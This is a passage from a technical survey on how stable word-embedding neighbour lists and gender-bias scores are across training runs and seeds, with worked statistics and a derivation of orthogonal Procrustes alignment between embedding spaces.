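Methods with fewer random steps generally give steadier lists of neighbours. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding (2024)* tested SINr-NR, which builds word vectors from communities in a network of co-occurring words and makes random choices only when it finds those communities. Its neighbours changed little across ten models. With SPINE, a method for producing sparse vectors that people can interpret more easily, more than 80 per cent of the neighbours changed in most cases.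 So vectors designed for interpretation can be among the least repeatable. *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability* (Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn) traces conflicting reports about the stability of PPMI with SVD to the way the software drops frequent words. A simple change to this step made the method more stable than the others compared, with accuracy on a par with skip-gram.

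### Why small changes reorder a list

A nearest-neighbour list ranks words by cosine, and many candidates have almost the same cosine. Suppose that a word's average cosine over many runs is 0.01 higher with one candidate than with another, and that retraining adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each cosine. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.02, or about 0.028. The gap is only 0.35 of this amount, so the lower-ranked candidate comes out ahead in about 36 per cent of runs. The same calculation for other gaps gives:

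| Gap between the average cosines | Runs that reverse the order | Pairs of runs that disagree about the order | Sets of three runs that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36% | 46% | 31% |
| 0.02 | 24% | 36% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 7% | 89% |
| 0.10 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 99.9% |

At a gap of 0.01, two runs order the two candidates differently almost half the time, but at 0.10 they almost never do. Real lists have more than two candidates, which makes agreement less likely. If five words had equal average cosines, three runs would all rank the same one first only 4 per cent of the time. The value of r@1 can therefore be low even if the space has not changed much.

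The noise level of 0.02 is an assumption. *Investigating the Stability of Concrete Nouns in Word Embeddings*, by Pierrejean and Tanguy, reports that over five runs on the British National Corpus, the cosine of "telescope" with "wavelength" averaged 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.013, and its cosine with "lens" averaged 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the noise in the two cosines is independent, "lens" would be closer to "telescope" than "wavelength" is in only about one run in 6,000. But a gap of 0.01 between two cosines would still reverse in about a quarter of runs if the noise level were 0.01, half the assumed one.

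The calculation also assumes that candidates vary independently from run to run, which probably overstates the problem for words with similar meanings. If two candidates move together, part of the noise cancels in their difference. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 0.01 reverses in 31 per cent of runs instead of 36. But rare words tend to have noisier vectors than common ones, so a rare word may be at the top of a list in one run and missing from it in the next.

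In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) measured another kind of uncertainty that affects such rankings, which comes from sparse data rather than the random seed. Their method, GloVe-V, holds the context vectors and constants of a trained GloVe model fixed, so finding each word's vector becomes an ordinary regression problem. The remaining errors show how precisely the co-occurrence counts determine that vector. In American English texts from 1900 to 1999, the positions of rare words such as "rigs" were much less certain than those of common words such as "she". The team reports that accounting for this uncertainty can change conclusions about which words are alike, and it puts an interval around each cosine when ranking health-care occupations by similarity to "doctor". This uncertainty is a further reason not to trust small differences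 in a ranking.

Small margins also explain why benchmarks miss the instability. A benchmark such as WordSim-353 mixes near-synonyms with unrelated words, so the cosines of its pairs vary widely. Suppose these cosines have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the noise is again 0.02. The reliability of the differences between pairs is then 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0004), or about 0.98, and the correlation with human ratings hardly changes from run to run. The words at the top of a neighbour list all have high, similar cosines, so the same noise affects their order much more.

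If this explanation is right, words whose closest neighbours stand out from the rest should have steadier lists. Pierrejean and Tanguy tried to predict each word's variation from a single run, using six properties of the word. These explained between 39 and 48 per cent of the variance. The best predictor was the cosine similarity between the word and its nearest neighbour, which alone accounted for about 20 per cent. Words with a very close neighbour usually varied less, but some still varied a lot. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the cosine measures how close the nearest neighbour is, not how far the closest neighbours stand out from the rest.

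The stable groups of words fit it better. They included "am", "pm" and "noon", terms for family members, and a set of antibiotics in the biology papers. If 25 such words are all far from the rest of the vocabulary, they can swap positions without changing the overlap.

### Which words and settings give stable lists

Studies disagree about how a word's frequency relates to its stability. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* found that average stability rose with frequency, but that stability varied widely at every frequency level. Pierrejean and Tanguy found more variation among both the rarest and the most frequent words than among those in between. The unstable frequent words included "gene" and "protein" in the biology papers and "language" in the linguistics papers, which researchers in those fields would want to look up. In their work on concrete nouns, Pierrejean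 and Tanguy report correlations of −0.15 to −0.42 between frequency and variation, which means that less frequent words tended to vary more, although they state the opposite.

*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* concludes that a word's frequency is not a major factor in its stability. The team used a linear regression to predict how much the nearest neighbours of 2,521 words overlapped across pairs of embedding spaces, based on properties of the words, the texts and the algorithms. The full model explained about 30 per cent of the variance (R² = 0.301). Removing frequency did not lower the R², and raw frequency alone explained less than 1 per cent of the variance.

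This is weaker evidence about retraining than it may seem, because the two spaces in a pair could differ in corpus, algorithm and number of dimensions as well as in seed. Whether the two corpora matched was one of the strongest predictors of stability. The 2,521 words also had to occur in all seven of the study's corpora, which excluded many rare words and so narrowed the range of frequencies tested. A straight line fitted to raw word counts can also miss a relationship that depends on how many times more common one word is than another. In the same study's simpler test, which varied only the seed of word2vec on a single corpus, rare words were less stable than frequent ones, and words of medium frequency varied greatly in stability.

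These results suggest that very rare words usually have unstable neighbours, but that frequent words do not always have stable ones. Stability also differs by part of speech. In the regression data, the average overlap was 47 per cent for numerals, 30 per cent for nouns and 22 per cent for punctuation marks. Pierrejean and Tanguy found that proper nouns varied most, and that words with many senses or a wide variety of contexts also tended to vary more.

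In the two general corpora that Pierrejean and Tanguy examined, the nearest neighbours of abstract nouns such as "legacy" and "succession" varied somewhat more than those of concrete nouns such as "kitchen", though the correlation between concreteness and variation was only −0.16. The relationship was reversed in the linguistics papers, where technical terms such as "recall" and "precision" were very stable. "Carrot", "turtle" and "umbrella" were unstable because they appeared only about 100 times each, in example sentences. The effect of concreteness on stability therefore depends on how the corpus uses the words.

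More text does not reliably make neighbours more stable either. Hellrich and Hahn's newer English corpus was about 33 times as large as their older one, and agreement after ten epochs was higher, at 0.57 compared with 0.40. Their newer German corpus was four times as large as the older one, but agreement was slightly lower, at 0.53 compared with 0.54. The older English and German corpora were almost the same size, yet agreement was 0.40 for English and 0.54 for German. Pierrejean and Tanguy found that 22 per cent of neighbours changed in a web corpus of three billion words, compared with 17 per cent in the British National Corpus, which has 100 million. This may be because almost seven times as many words in the web corpus passed the threshold of 100 occurrences, so there were more candidates for the same 25 places.

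*Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* found that the overlap between the nearest neighbours produced by different seeds rose with the number of dimensions for word2vec, GloVe and fastText, but levelled off at about 300. Training for more epochs made word2vec more stable and had little effect on fastText, whereas the overlap for GloVe rose until the fifth epoch and then fell. Pierrejean and Tanguy found in *Towards Qualitative Word Embeddings Evaluation* that changing just one training parameter can massively alter a space.

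The rule of thumb about 300 dimensions does not apply to other kinds of embeddings. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) examined methods that assign vectors to the nodes of a network, such as papers that cite one another or users who are friends. They ran five methods 30 times on each of seven networks for most sizes from 4 to 4,096 dimensions. The neighbour lists of node2vec, which applies the idea of word2vec to random walks through the network, generally became more stable as dimensions increased. With GraphSAGE, a neural network that combines information from neighbouring nodes, stability peaked at an intermediate size and then fell. The most stable size often differed from the one that gave the best predictions, so choosing dimensions for stability alone may make the vectors less useful.

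Languages may differ too, but the evidence is less clear. *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea, 2020) compared 26 languages using both Wikipedia and the Bible, and 97 languages using the Bible alone. For GloVe models trained on different samples of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, the average overlap of a word's ten nearest neighbours was 2.46 per cent in Vietnamese and 0.58 per cent in Korean. These low figures reflect a change of text as well as a new run, and many of the words in such small samples are rare. The Bible was too small to split into samples, so the study used five seeds on the same text.

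Languages that use more prefixes and suffixes tended to have less stable neighbours. Burdick and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may not treat variants such as "walk", "walked" and "walking" consistently. Dividing the same amount of text among more word forms also leaves fewer examples of each, which may contribute. Their regression on grammatical features had an R² of 0.96, but it used far more features than its 37 languages, so a close fit is unsurprising. When they predicted each language's stability from the others, the average error was 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for guessing the average. This improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

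### When a new list changes the interpretation

Hellrich and Hahn's results made them sceptical of using skip-gram neighbourhoods to capture what words mean. Their examples show that how much a change of neighbour matters depends on the claim being made. In the fiction of 1900–1904, the nearest neighbour of "guess" was "reckon" in two runs and "suppose" in the third. Either would support a historian's conclusion that "guess" was a verb of opinion. For "check", the nearest neighbour was "cheque" in two runs and "checked" in the third. This difference could matter more, because only "cheque" points to banking.

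The nearest neighbour of "romantic" in the three runs was "lazzaroni" (the poor of Naples), "fanciful" and "melancholies" respectively. Depending on the run, a literary historian could connect the word with Italian travel, imagination or sadness. Each interpretation might be correct, but no single run is good evidence for choosing one. A longer list of neighbours might show that all three associations recur, or that only one does.

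Lists with little overlap can still support the same interpretation. The three lists for "international" shared only 40 per cent of their words, but nearly all the words fitted the same theme. One list had "metropolitan" and "philadelphia", another "ballet" and "whitney", and the third "jazz" and "glimmerglass", the name of an opera festival. The claim that arts coverage used "international" mainly in connection with cultural institutions and events would probably hold in all three runs, but a claim about one particular institution would not.

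Burdick and colleagues give an example in which the overlap is higher but a theme still changes. They trained GloVe on three different samples of Wikipedia and found an average overlap of 67 per cent for "rock". All three lists contained "punk", "indie" and "band", so the musical sense was stable. "Climbing" appeared only in the second and third lists, and "sedimentary" only in the second. Someone with only the first list might conclude that Wikipedia's writers used the word almost exclusively for music. Because the samples also differed, the change cannot be attributed to the seed alone, but the same problem could arise with any rare second sense.

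A claim about a group of related words seems more likely to survive retraining than a claim about how individual neighbours rank. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* clustered the words of a Wikipedia sample by how many nearest neighbours they shared, and repeated this for up to ten seeds. Agreement between the clusterings fell with the first added runs and then levelled off, and a large majority of the links within clusters remained in every run.

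People can find a theme in almost any list of words after seeing it, so a stricter approach is to define the claim beforehand. A researcher might predict that at least six of the ten nearest neighbours of "international" will be names or terms from the arts, fix the rules for what counts, and have someone who does not know the hypothesis classify the neighbours from each run. If three runs give counts of eight, seven and nine, the claim has survived retraining, even though many of the words have changed. If they give nine, three and six, the first run was misleading.

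### What overlap cannot detect

Neighbour overlap counts every replacement equally, so replacing "reckon" with "suppose" lowers it as much as replacing "reckon" with "sedimentary". It also ignores order, so the first and tenth neighbours can swap places without affecting it. Yet in a list of ten, a word that slips from tenth to eleventh place counts as lost, just like one that falls to ten-thousandth.

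Schumacher and colleagues show how much this strictness can matter. Besides the Jaccard similarity of neighbour lists, they used second-order cosine similarity. This measure combines the target word's neighbours from both runs, lists the target's cosine with each of them in each run, and takes the cosine between the two lists. In the earlier example, retraining lowers the cosine of "river" with "stream" from 0.96 to 0.60 and leaves its cosine with "lake" at 0.80. The nearest neighbour changes from "stream" to "lake", so the overlap at k = 1 is zero. But the second-order similarity, the cosine between (0.96, 0.80) and (0.60, 0.80), is about 0.97.

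For most of the methods that Schumacher and colleagues tested, this second-order measure came close to its maximum of 1, while the Jaccard similarity rarely did. This supports the idea that many lost neighbours have not moved far. But the second-order measure is very lenient, because a target's cosines with its nearest neighbours are normally all positive and of similar size, and two such lists almost automatically have a high cosine. In the example, the measure was 0.97 even though the target's cosine with "stream" had dropped from 0.96 to 0.60.

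Overlap also doesn't measure how the rest of the space is arranged. Two runs could give every word the same neighbours but place the groups themselves differently, for example with the antibiotics near the names of bacteria in one run and near the names of laboratory chemicals in the other. Overlap can also be raised by "hubs", words that are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, if the same hubs appear in every run. This shared presence reveals nothing specific about the target word. Pierrejean and Tanguy looked for hubs and found only small clusters, such as surnames in the British National Corpus.

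Despite these limits, neighbour overlap helps predict practical effects. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* trained embeddings on Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, built classifiers on each, and counted how many predictions differed. Overlap was among the best of the measures tested at predicting this disagreement. Training embeddings on just 1 per cent more text could change 15 per cent of the predictions in a task that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Low overlap is therefore a good reason to examine more runs before drawing conclusions, though high overlap shows only that the list of neighbours is repeatable, not that it reflects meaning.

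## Do measurements of bias stay the same?

A bias score expresses an association, such as the one between "nurse" and women, as a single number. In static embeddings, most gender bias scores are at least moderately reliable across training runs, even where neighbour lists change a lot. Bias measurements on BERT and other language models have varied more, although researchers usually measure bias differently in these models.

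### How to build a bias score

A bias score measures the gender bias of a target word, such as "poetry", using a base pair of words that differ in gender, such as "father" and "mother". A formula called the scoring rule turns the vectors of these three words into a number, which is positive here if the target word leans male. Researchers often average the scores over several base pairs. To score a concept such as the arts, they also average over several target words.

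Du and colleagues compare three scoring rules. Write w for the vector of the target word and m and f for those of the male and female words. The commonest rule, which they call DB/WA (direct bias / word association), is a difference between two cosines:

DB/WA = cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA), which measures how far w extends in the direction from f to m:

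RIPA = w · (m − f) / ‖m − f‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The neighbourhood bias metric (NBM) looks at the k nearest neighbours of the target word, usually 100, and classifies each as male or female by its own DB/WA score:

NBM = (male neighbours − female neighbours) / k

If 60 neighbours lean male and 40 lean female, the NBM is 0.2.

RIPA depends on the lengths of the vectors but DB/WA doesn't, so the two can have opposite signs. For example, if w = (4, 3), m = (5, 0) and f = (0, 10), the cosines of w with m and f are 0.8 and 0.6, so DB/WA is 0.2, a male bias. RIPA is (20 − 30)/11.18, or −0.89, a female bias.

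Like cosines, all three scores stay the same when the vectors are rotated, but change when single axes are stretched. If one run's vectors are all 10 per cent longer than another's, its RIPA scores are also 10 per cent larger, while the other two scores stay the same.

### WEAT and its p-value

The best-known bias measure compares whole groups of words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. WEAT uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single target word w is

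s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

For example, X might hold 25 flowers, Y 25 insects, A 25 pleasant words and B 25 unpleasant ones. With ready-made GloVe vectors, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50, out of a maximum of 2, and a p-value below 10⁻⁷.

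This p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the 50 target words, divides them at random into two groups of 25, and recalculates the difference between the groups. The p-value is the share of such divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. A low value shows that flowers and insects differ more than random groups of these words would. But every division uses vectors from the same run, so the p-value doesn't measure how much the result would change with retraining. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they have "no way to observe variation between subjects or between trials".

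In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 20 word2vec models on news and Wikipedia text, changing only the seed. They then applied several versions of WEAT to each model. All the models scored between 76.2 and 76.7 per cent on analogy questions. Associations with gender were strong and consistent across the models, but in the three tests on race, whether an association was statistically significant often depended on the seed.

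The race tests may be less stable because they use first names, some of which are rare, and the vectors of rare words tend to be noisier. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had to drop several African American names that occurred too rarely in their corpus. But D'Amour and colleagues note that the training text also affects which associations vary.

### Reliability across seeds

Du and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in a table of scores that comes from lasting differences between its rows. Suppose the table is for the target word "nurse", with one row per base pair and one column per training run. The version of the ICC that they use for seeds estimates

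ICC = variance between rows / (variance between rows + variance between runs + remaining variance)

The variance between runs covers shifts that affect all rows at once. If the standard deviation is 0.05 between rows, 0.01 between runs and 0.02 for the remaining noise, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0001 + 0.0004), or 0.83. This is the reliability of a score from a single run, the kind of score most studies report.

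They trained SGNS and GloVe on two Reddit forums, about science and history, and on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 32 seeds for each pairing of corpus and algorithm, which made 192 models. They then scored words, up to the whole vocabulary of each corpus, against 23 base pairs. Most target words and most base pairs had an ICC above 0.6, whichever rule they used. An ICC of 0.6 means that 40 per cent of the variance is noise. Under the guideline they cite, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate and values above 0.9 are excellent.

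The rows for a target word's ICC are base pairs, so it measures whether the same base pairs give the word a higher score in every run, not whether the word's average bias is stable. Suppose all 23 base pairs give "librarian" nearly the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the noise is the same as for "nurse". The ICC is then 0.0001/0.0006, or 0.17, although the scores are as stable as those for "nurse". For a base pair, the rows are target words, so the ICC measures whether differences between words such as "nurse" and "engineer" reappear in other runs. This is usually what researchers want to know, and most base pairs had high ICCs.

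Bias scores were less reliable for rare words. With SGNS on the Wikipedia corpus, 0.1 per cent of the full vocabulary had an ICC below 0.5, compared with 0.01 per cent of a list of 10,000 common words, which is a single word. A regression over all corpora and both algorithms gives better evidence, and it also found that reliability rose with frequency. The strongest predictor of reliability was how little a word's vector moved between runs after the best rotation to align them. The choice of algorithm alone explained 18 per cent of the variance in reliability, while the choice of scoring rule explained 0.4 per cent. Singular base pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than plural ones such as "boys" and "girls".

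### Rules that correlate but disagree

Scores from the three rules correlated strongly over target words, at 0.92 between DB/WA and RIPA, 0.90 between DB/WA and NBM, and 0.84 between RIPA and NBM. But when Du and colleagues calculated an ICC with the three rules, rather than seeds, as columns, most words and base pairs had low values. This version of the ICC leaves out the variance between columns, so a rule that consistently gives higher scores than another doesn't lower it.

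One possible reason is scale. A correlation ignores the size of the units, but the ICC does not. For two rules with correlation r and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this version of the ICC equals

2rσ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two rules' scores correlate at r = 0.92, the ICC is 0.92 when the scores spread equally widely, but 0.35 when one rule's scores spread five times as widely as the other's.

Another reason is that the correlation and the ICC of a target word compare different things. The correlation is calculated across many words, and all three rules separate "nurse" from "engineer". The ICC is calculated within a single word and measures whether the rules agree about which base pairs give it a high score. Suppose two rules use the same scale and the bias of words varies with a standard deviation of 0.10. For any one word, changing the base pair adds variation with a standard deviation of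 0.02 that both rules share, and variation with a standard deviation of 0.04 that is separate for each rule. The correlation over many words is then 0.0104/0.0120, or 0.87, but the ICC within a word is 0.0004/0.0020, or 0.20.

Differences in scale probably contribute to the low values for base pairs, which this second reason does not explain because the rows there are words. A ranking of occupations by bias may therefore be similar under DB/WA and RIPA, but the size of a score under one rule is of little use for predicting its size under the other.

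### Why an average can be steadier than a neighbour list

Small errors can reorder a neighbour list, but they affect a bias score less because the score averages cosines over many words, and independent errors partly cancel. If each word's cosine has an independent error of 0.02, the average over 100 words has an error of 0.002.

The errors are often not independent, however. Every occupation's score on the pair "he" and "she" uses the same two vectors. If retraining happens to move "she" closer to occupation words in general, all the scores shift together, and adding more occupations does not help. If any two errors have the correlation ρ, an average over n words has the standard deviation

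σ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single error. For σ = 0.02 this gives:

| Words averaged | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 words to 100 reduces the error only slightly. Adding base pairs may help more, because their errors come partly from different vectors. WEAT also subtracts one target set's result from the other's, which cancels any shift that affects both equally. But if "she" moves toward the family words but not the career words, the shift remains in the result.

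The neighbourhood rule uses neighbour lists, which are often unstable, but its scores were practically as reliable as those of DB/WA in the regression by Du and colleagues. The rule only counts how many of the 100 neighbours lean male, so replacing one male-leaning neighbour with another does not change the score.

### Language models

Most bias tests for language models examine what a model does with sentences, and the results can depend heavily on the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch (pretraining) five times on the same text. For each task, they then trained each of the five models further (fine-tuning) 20 times, which gave 100 models per task.

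In one task, the models rated how similar two sentences are. For each occupation, such as doctor, the team compared the rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with the rating for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They then correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. A high correlation means that the model relies on gender when it judges occupations. In a second task, the models decided whether a pronoun referred to a person named by occupation or to someone else in the sentence.

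In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained a smaller version of BERT 25 times and tested each model on Winogender, a similar pronoun task with 60 occupations.

| Study and task | Performance | Correlation with real gender ratios |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, sentence similarity | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| D'Amour and colleagues, pronouns | 96.0 to 96.5% correct | 0.26 to 0.51 |
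| Sellam and colleagues, pronouns | 62.6 ± 1.2% correct | 0.1 to 0.7 |

In all three cases, models that did almost equally well on the task differed greatly in bias. Choosing the most accurate model would not have helped much, because the rank correlation between performance and bias across the models of D'Amour and colleagues was only 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns.

Pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed to the variation in bias. D'Amour and colleagues report F statistics, which compare the variation between pretraining runs with the variation among fine-tunings of the same run. With 20 fine-tunings per run, the formula (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 20) gives the ICC, which is the share of the variance that comes from pretraining. This share is 0.30 for sentence similarity (F = 9.66) and 0.26 for pronouns (F = 7.91). The rest arises between fine-tunings of the same model. These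 shares are rough because there were only five pretraining runs.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a benchmark that checks whether a model gives higher probability to stereotyped completions of a sentence. The overall score, which also rewards sensible language, varied by 3.35 points across the five models. The top six models on the public leaderboard differed by less, even though they varied in size, design and training data. Scores for single categories, such as religion or profession, tended to vary more than the overall score, so an average over categories can look stable even when the stereotypes in particular categories change.

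These results do not prove that contextual representations are inherently less stable than static embeddings, because Du and colleagues measured associations between vectors, while most of the BERT results come from finished systems with an extra stage of training. Race associations in word2vec's static embeddings also depended on the seed.

The variation matters most when researchers test whether a remedy works. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 models for another 50,000 steps on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26, a clear difference when each model was compared with its own retrained version (p = 0.001). But individual models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 before and from 0.0 to 0.4 after, so someone who compared one untreated model with one treated model from a different seed could have concluded that swapping pronouns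 increases bias.

They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. The average correlation was lower still, at 0.19, but the further drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.13) when they allowed for chance in both the seeds and the occupations. Allowing only for the seeds gave p = 0.005. With 25 runs, the main source of uncertainty was having only 60 occupations, and more runs would not have reduced it.

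### Real differences or noisy tests

Bias scores may vary between seeds because the test is noisy rather than because the models really differ in bias. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used several benchmarks to measure gender bias in ten runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The scores varied widely between seeds, which they attribute to small benchmarks and poor test items, though they did not test this directly.

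The BERT results suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. Fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar biases, which random scoring errors would not produce. D'Amour and colleagues also examined how 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained model differed in their similarity ratings. At the extremes of the main pattern of disagreement, some models treated "man" and "nurse" or "woman" and "carpenter" as contradictory, while others did not. Even so, all of these models were tested on the same sentences, and a new set might rank them differently, particularly in Winogender, which has only 12 sentences per occupation.

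More recent studies have mainly repeated fine-tuning, since pretraining a large model several times is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. Bias scores varied moderately across three fine-tuning seeds, somewhat more than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Bias scores averaged over the seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned model. In more than two-thirds of cases, most seeds showed the same direction of bias as the original or the difference was not significant. A real discrepancy remained in the other cases, which made up as much as a third of the total.

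Measurements inside the network can be much steadier. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representation of social groups. It reports fine-tuning a Llama model three times on each of two datasets, with different seeds. The average shift was 0.291 on one dataset and −0.051 on the other, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.003 in each case. But all the runs on each dataset started from the same pretrained model, with much of the internal geometry already in place, so they cannot show how much the measured bias would change after a new pretraining run.

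### Word lists and word frequency

Even a perfectly repeatable score can depend on which words the researcher chose. Ethayarajh and colleagues used WEAT to compare "door" with "curtain", and found that "door" was more male when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine" but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Retraining might not reveal this problem, because each choice of words could give the same answer every time.

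The example is extreme because each set contains a single word. The WEAT effect size is then always 2 or −2, since the standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them. Ethayarajh and colleagues report an effect size of 2 for "dog" and "cat" on "womanly" and "manly", although the difference in cosines was only 0.001. If that is the average over many runs and retraining adds noise of 0.02 to the difference, the sign would reverse in 48 per cent of runs, and the effect size would jump between 2 and −2. The p-value doesn't help either, because two words allow only two arrangements.

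Longer lists reduce the problem but do not remove it. Du and colleagues measured how well the 23 base pairs agree with Cronbach's alpha, which for n equally variable items with an average correlation of r equals

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Most of their alpha values reached 0.7, a common threshold for acceptable consistency. But with 23 base pairs, an alpha of 0.7 requires an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs. An average over all 23 may be usable even though two researchers who each pick a single pair could easily disagree. Agreement also depended on the corpus. Scores for mathematical target words, such as "algebra" and "addition", were consistent in the science forum but often inconsistent in the history forum.

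Reporting the spread of bias scores over training runs captures only part of their variability. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) gives the minimum, median and maximum RIPA score over ten trained embeddings, which shows how much the seed matters. But it warns that the way researchers pair the gendered words can also change the scores considerably. GloVe-V can put error bars on a bias score, but only for a given choice of words.

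Word frequency can produce a nonzero bias score even when the text contains no bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence table exactly. Suppose "door" is equally associated with a male and a female word, so that its dot product with each is 10. If the vectors have length 5 for "door", 4 for the male word and 5 for the female word, the cosines are 10/20 and 10/25. DB/WA is then 0.1, an apparent male bias that comes entirely from the vectors' lengths. Because a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs, DB/WA and WEAT are neutral in this case only if the two gendered words are equally frequent. RIPA gives zero because it subtracts the vectors before dividing by a length.

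The male bias that Valentini and colleagues found in shuffled text may be a practical example of this. Because such an error recurs with every seed, it can even make the measure look more reliable.

A score may also fail to predict the harm that prompted the measurement. In their review of bias measures, van der Wal and colleagues point to evidence that WEAT scores do not predict how biased a system built on the same embeddings will be. An engineer who wants to know whether a recruitment system treats women fairly therefore has to test the system itself, even if the scores of its word vectors are stable.

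## Aligning the spaces of two runs

Cosines, neighbour lists and most bias scores use vectors from a single run, so researchers can calculate them separately in each run and compare the results. They need to align the spaces when a comparison mixes vectors from different runs. For example, they might measure how far "nurse" has moved between two spaces, check whether coordinate 17 or a gender direction means the same thing in both, or test whether a classifier trained on one run's vectors works on another's.

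Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, make the same distinction for historical texts. They follow the cosine between two words from decade to decade without aligning the spaces, but they need alignment to measure how far a single word's vector has moved. PPMI vectors that have not been compressed with SVD don't need alignment for either measurement, because each coordinate corresponds to a particular context word and the axes are therefore already shared.

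### Finding the best rotation

Let A hold the vectors of n words from the first run, one word per column, and let B hold the vectors of the same words, in the same order, from the second. An orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one with QᵀQ = I, rotates or reflects the space. Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the Q that brings QA as close as possible to B, which means minimising

‖QA − B‖² = ‖QA‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(QABᵀ)

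The double bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so ‖QA‖ equals ‖A‖ and the first two terms are fixed. The best Q therefore maximises tr(QABᵀ), which is the sum of the dot products between each rotated vector and its counterpart in the second run.

Singular value decomposition writes BAᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ has the singular values s₁, s₂, …, none of them negative, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then ABᵀ = VΣUᵀ. Moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change the trace, so

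tr(QVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀQVΣ) = z₁₁s₁ + z₂₂s₂ + …

where Z = UᵀQV. Z is orthogonal because all its factors are, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and gives

Q = UVᵀ

For example, suppose the first run has "river" at (4, 3), "lake" at (5, 0) and "invoice" at (−3, 4), and the second has them at (−3, 4), (0, 5) and (−4, −3). The cosine between any two words is the same in both runs, yet the cosine between the two vectors for "river" is 0, as if the word had changed completely. Here BAᵀ has the rows (0, −25) and (50, 0). Its singular values are 50 and 25, V is the identity matrix, and U has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Q therefore equals U, a quarter turn that takes (x, y) to (−y, x) and moves all three words exactly onto their positions in the second run.

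Real runs never match this well, but a rotation will come close if the dot products within the two spaces are similar enough. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Embedding Models Meet* that if the dot products within two d-dimensional spaces differ by δ (as a root mean square), the best rotation leaves an average squared distance of at most √(2d) × δ between matching vectors. With 300 dimensions, vectors of length 1 and cosines that differ by 0.01, the limit is 0.245, so matching vectors have an average cosine of at least 0.88. This is a worst case, and when the team compared seven text-embedding models with one another, all the distances were well below the limit.

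### Why not use a more flexible map?

A general linear map can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so it never does worse than a rotation on the words used for fitting. In 300 dimensions it has 90,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 44,850 for a rotation.

The extra freedom can hide the differences researchers want to find. In the earlier example, stretching one axis by 3 changed which word was nearest to v. A linear map would undo the stretch and match the two spaces perfectly, even though their neighbours differ. A rotation would leave an error that reflects the difference in geometry.

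The problem is worse with few words. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, and no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send the words to any positions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves more generally that when there are at least as many dimensions as items, any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value whichever representations it compares.

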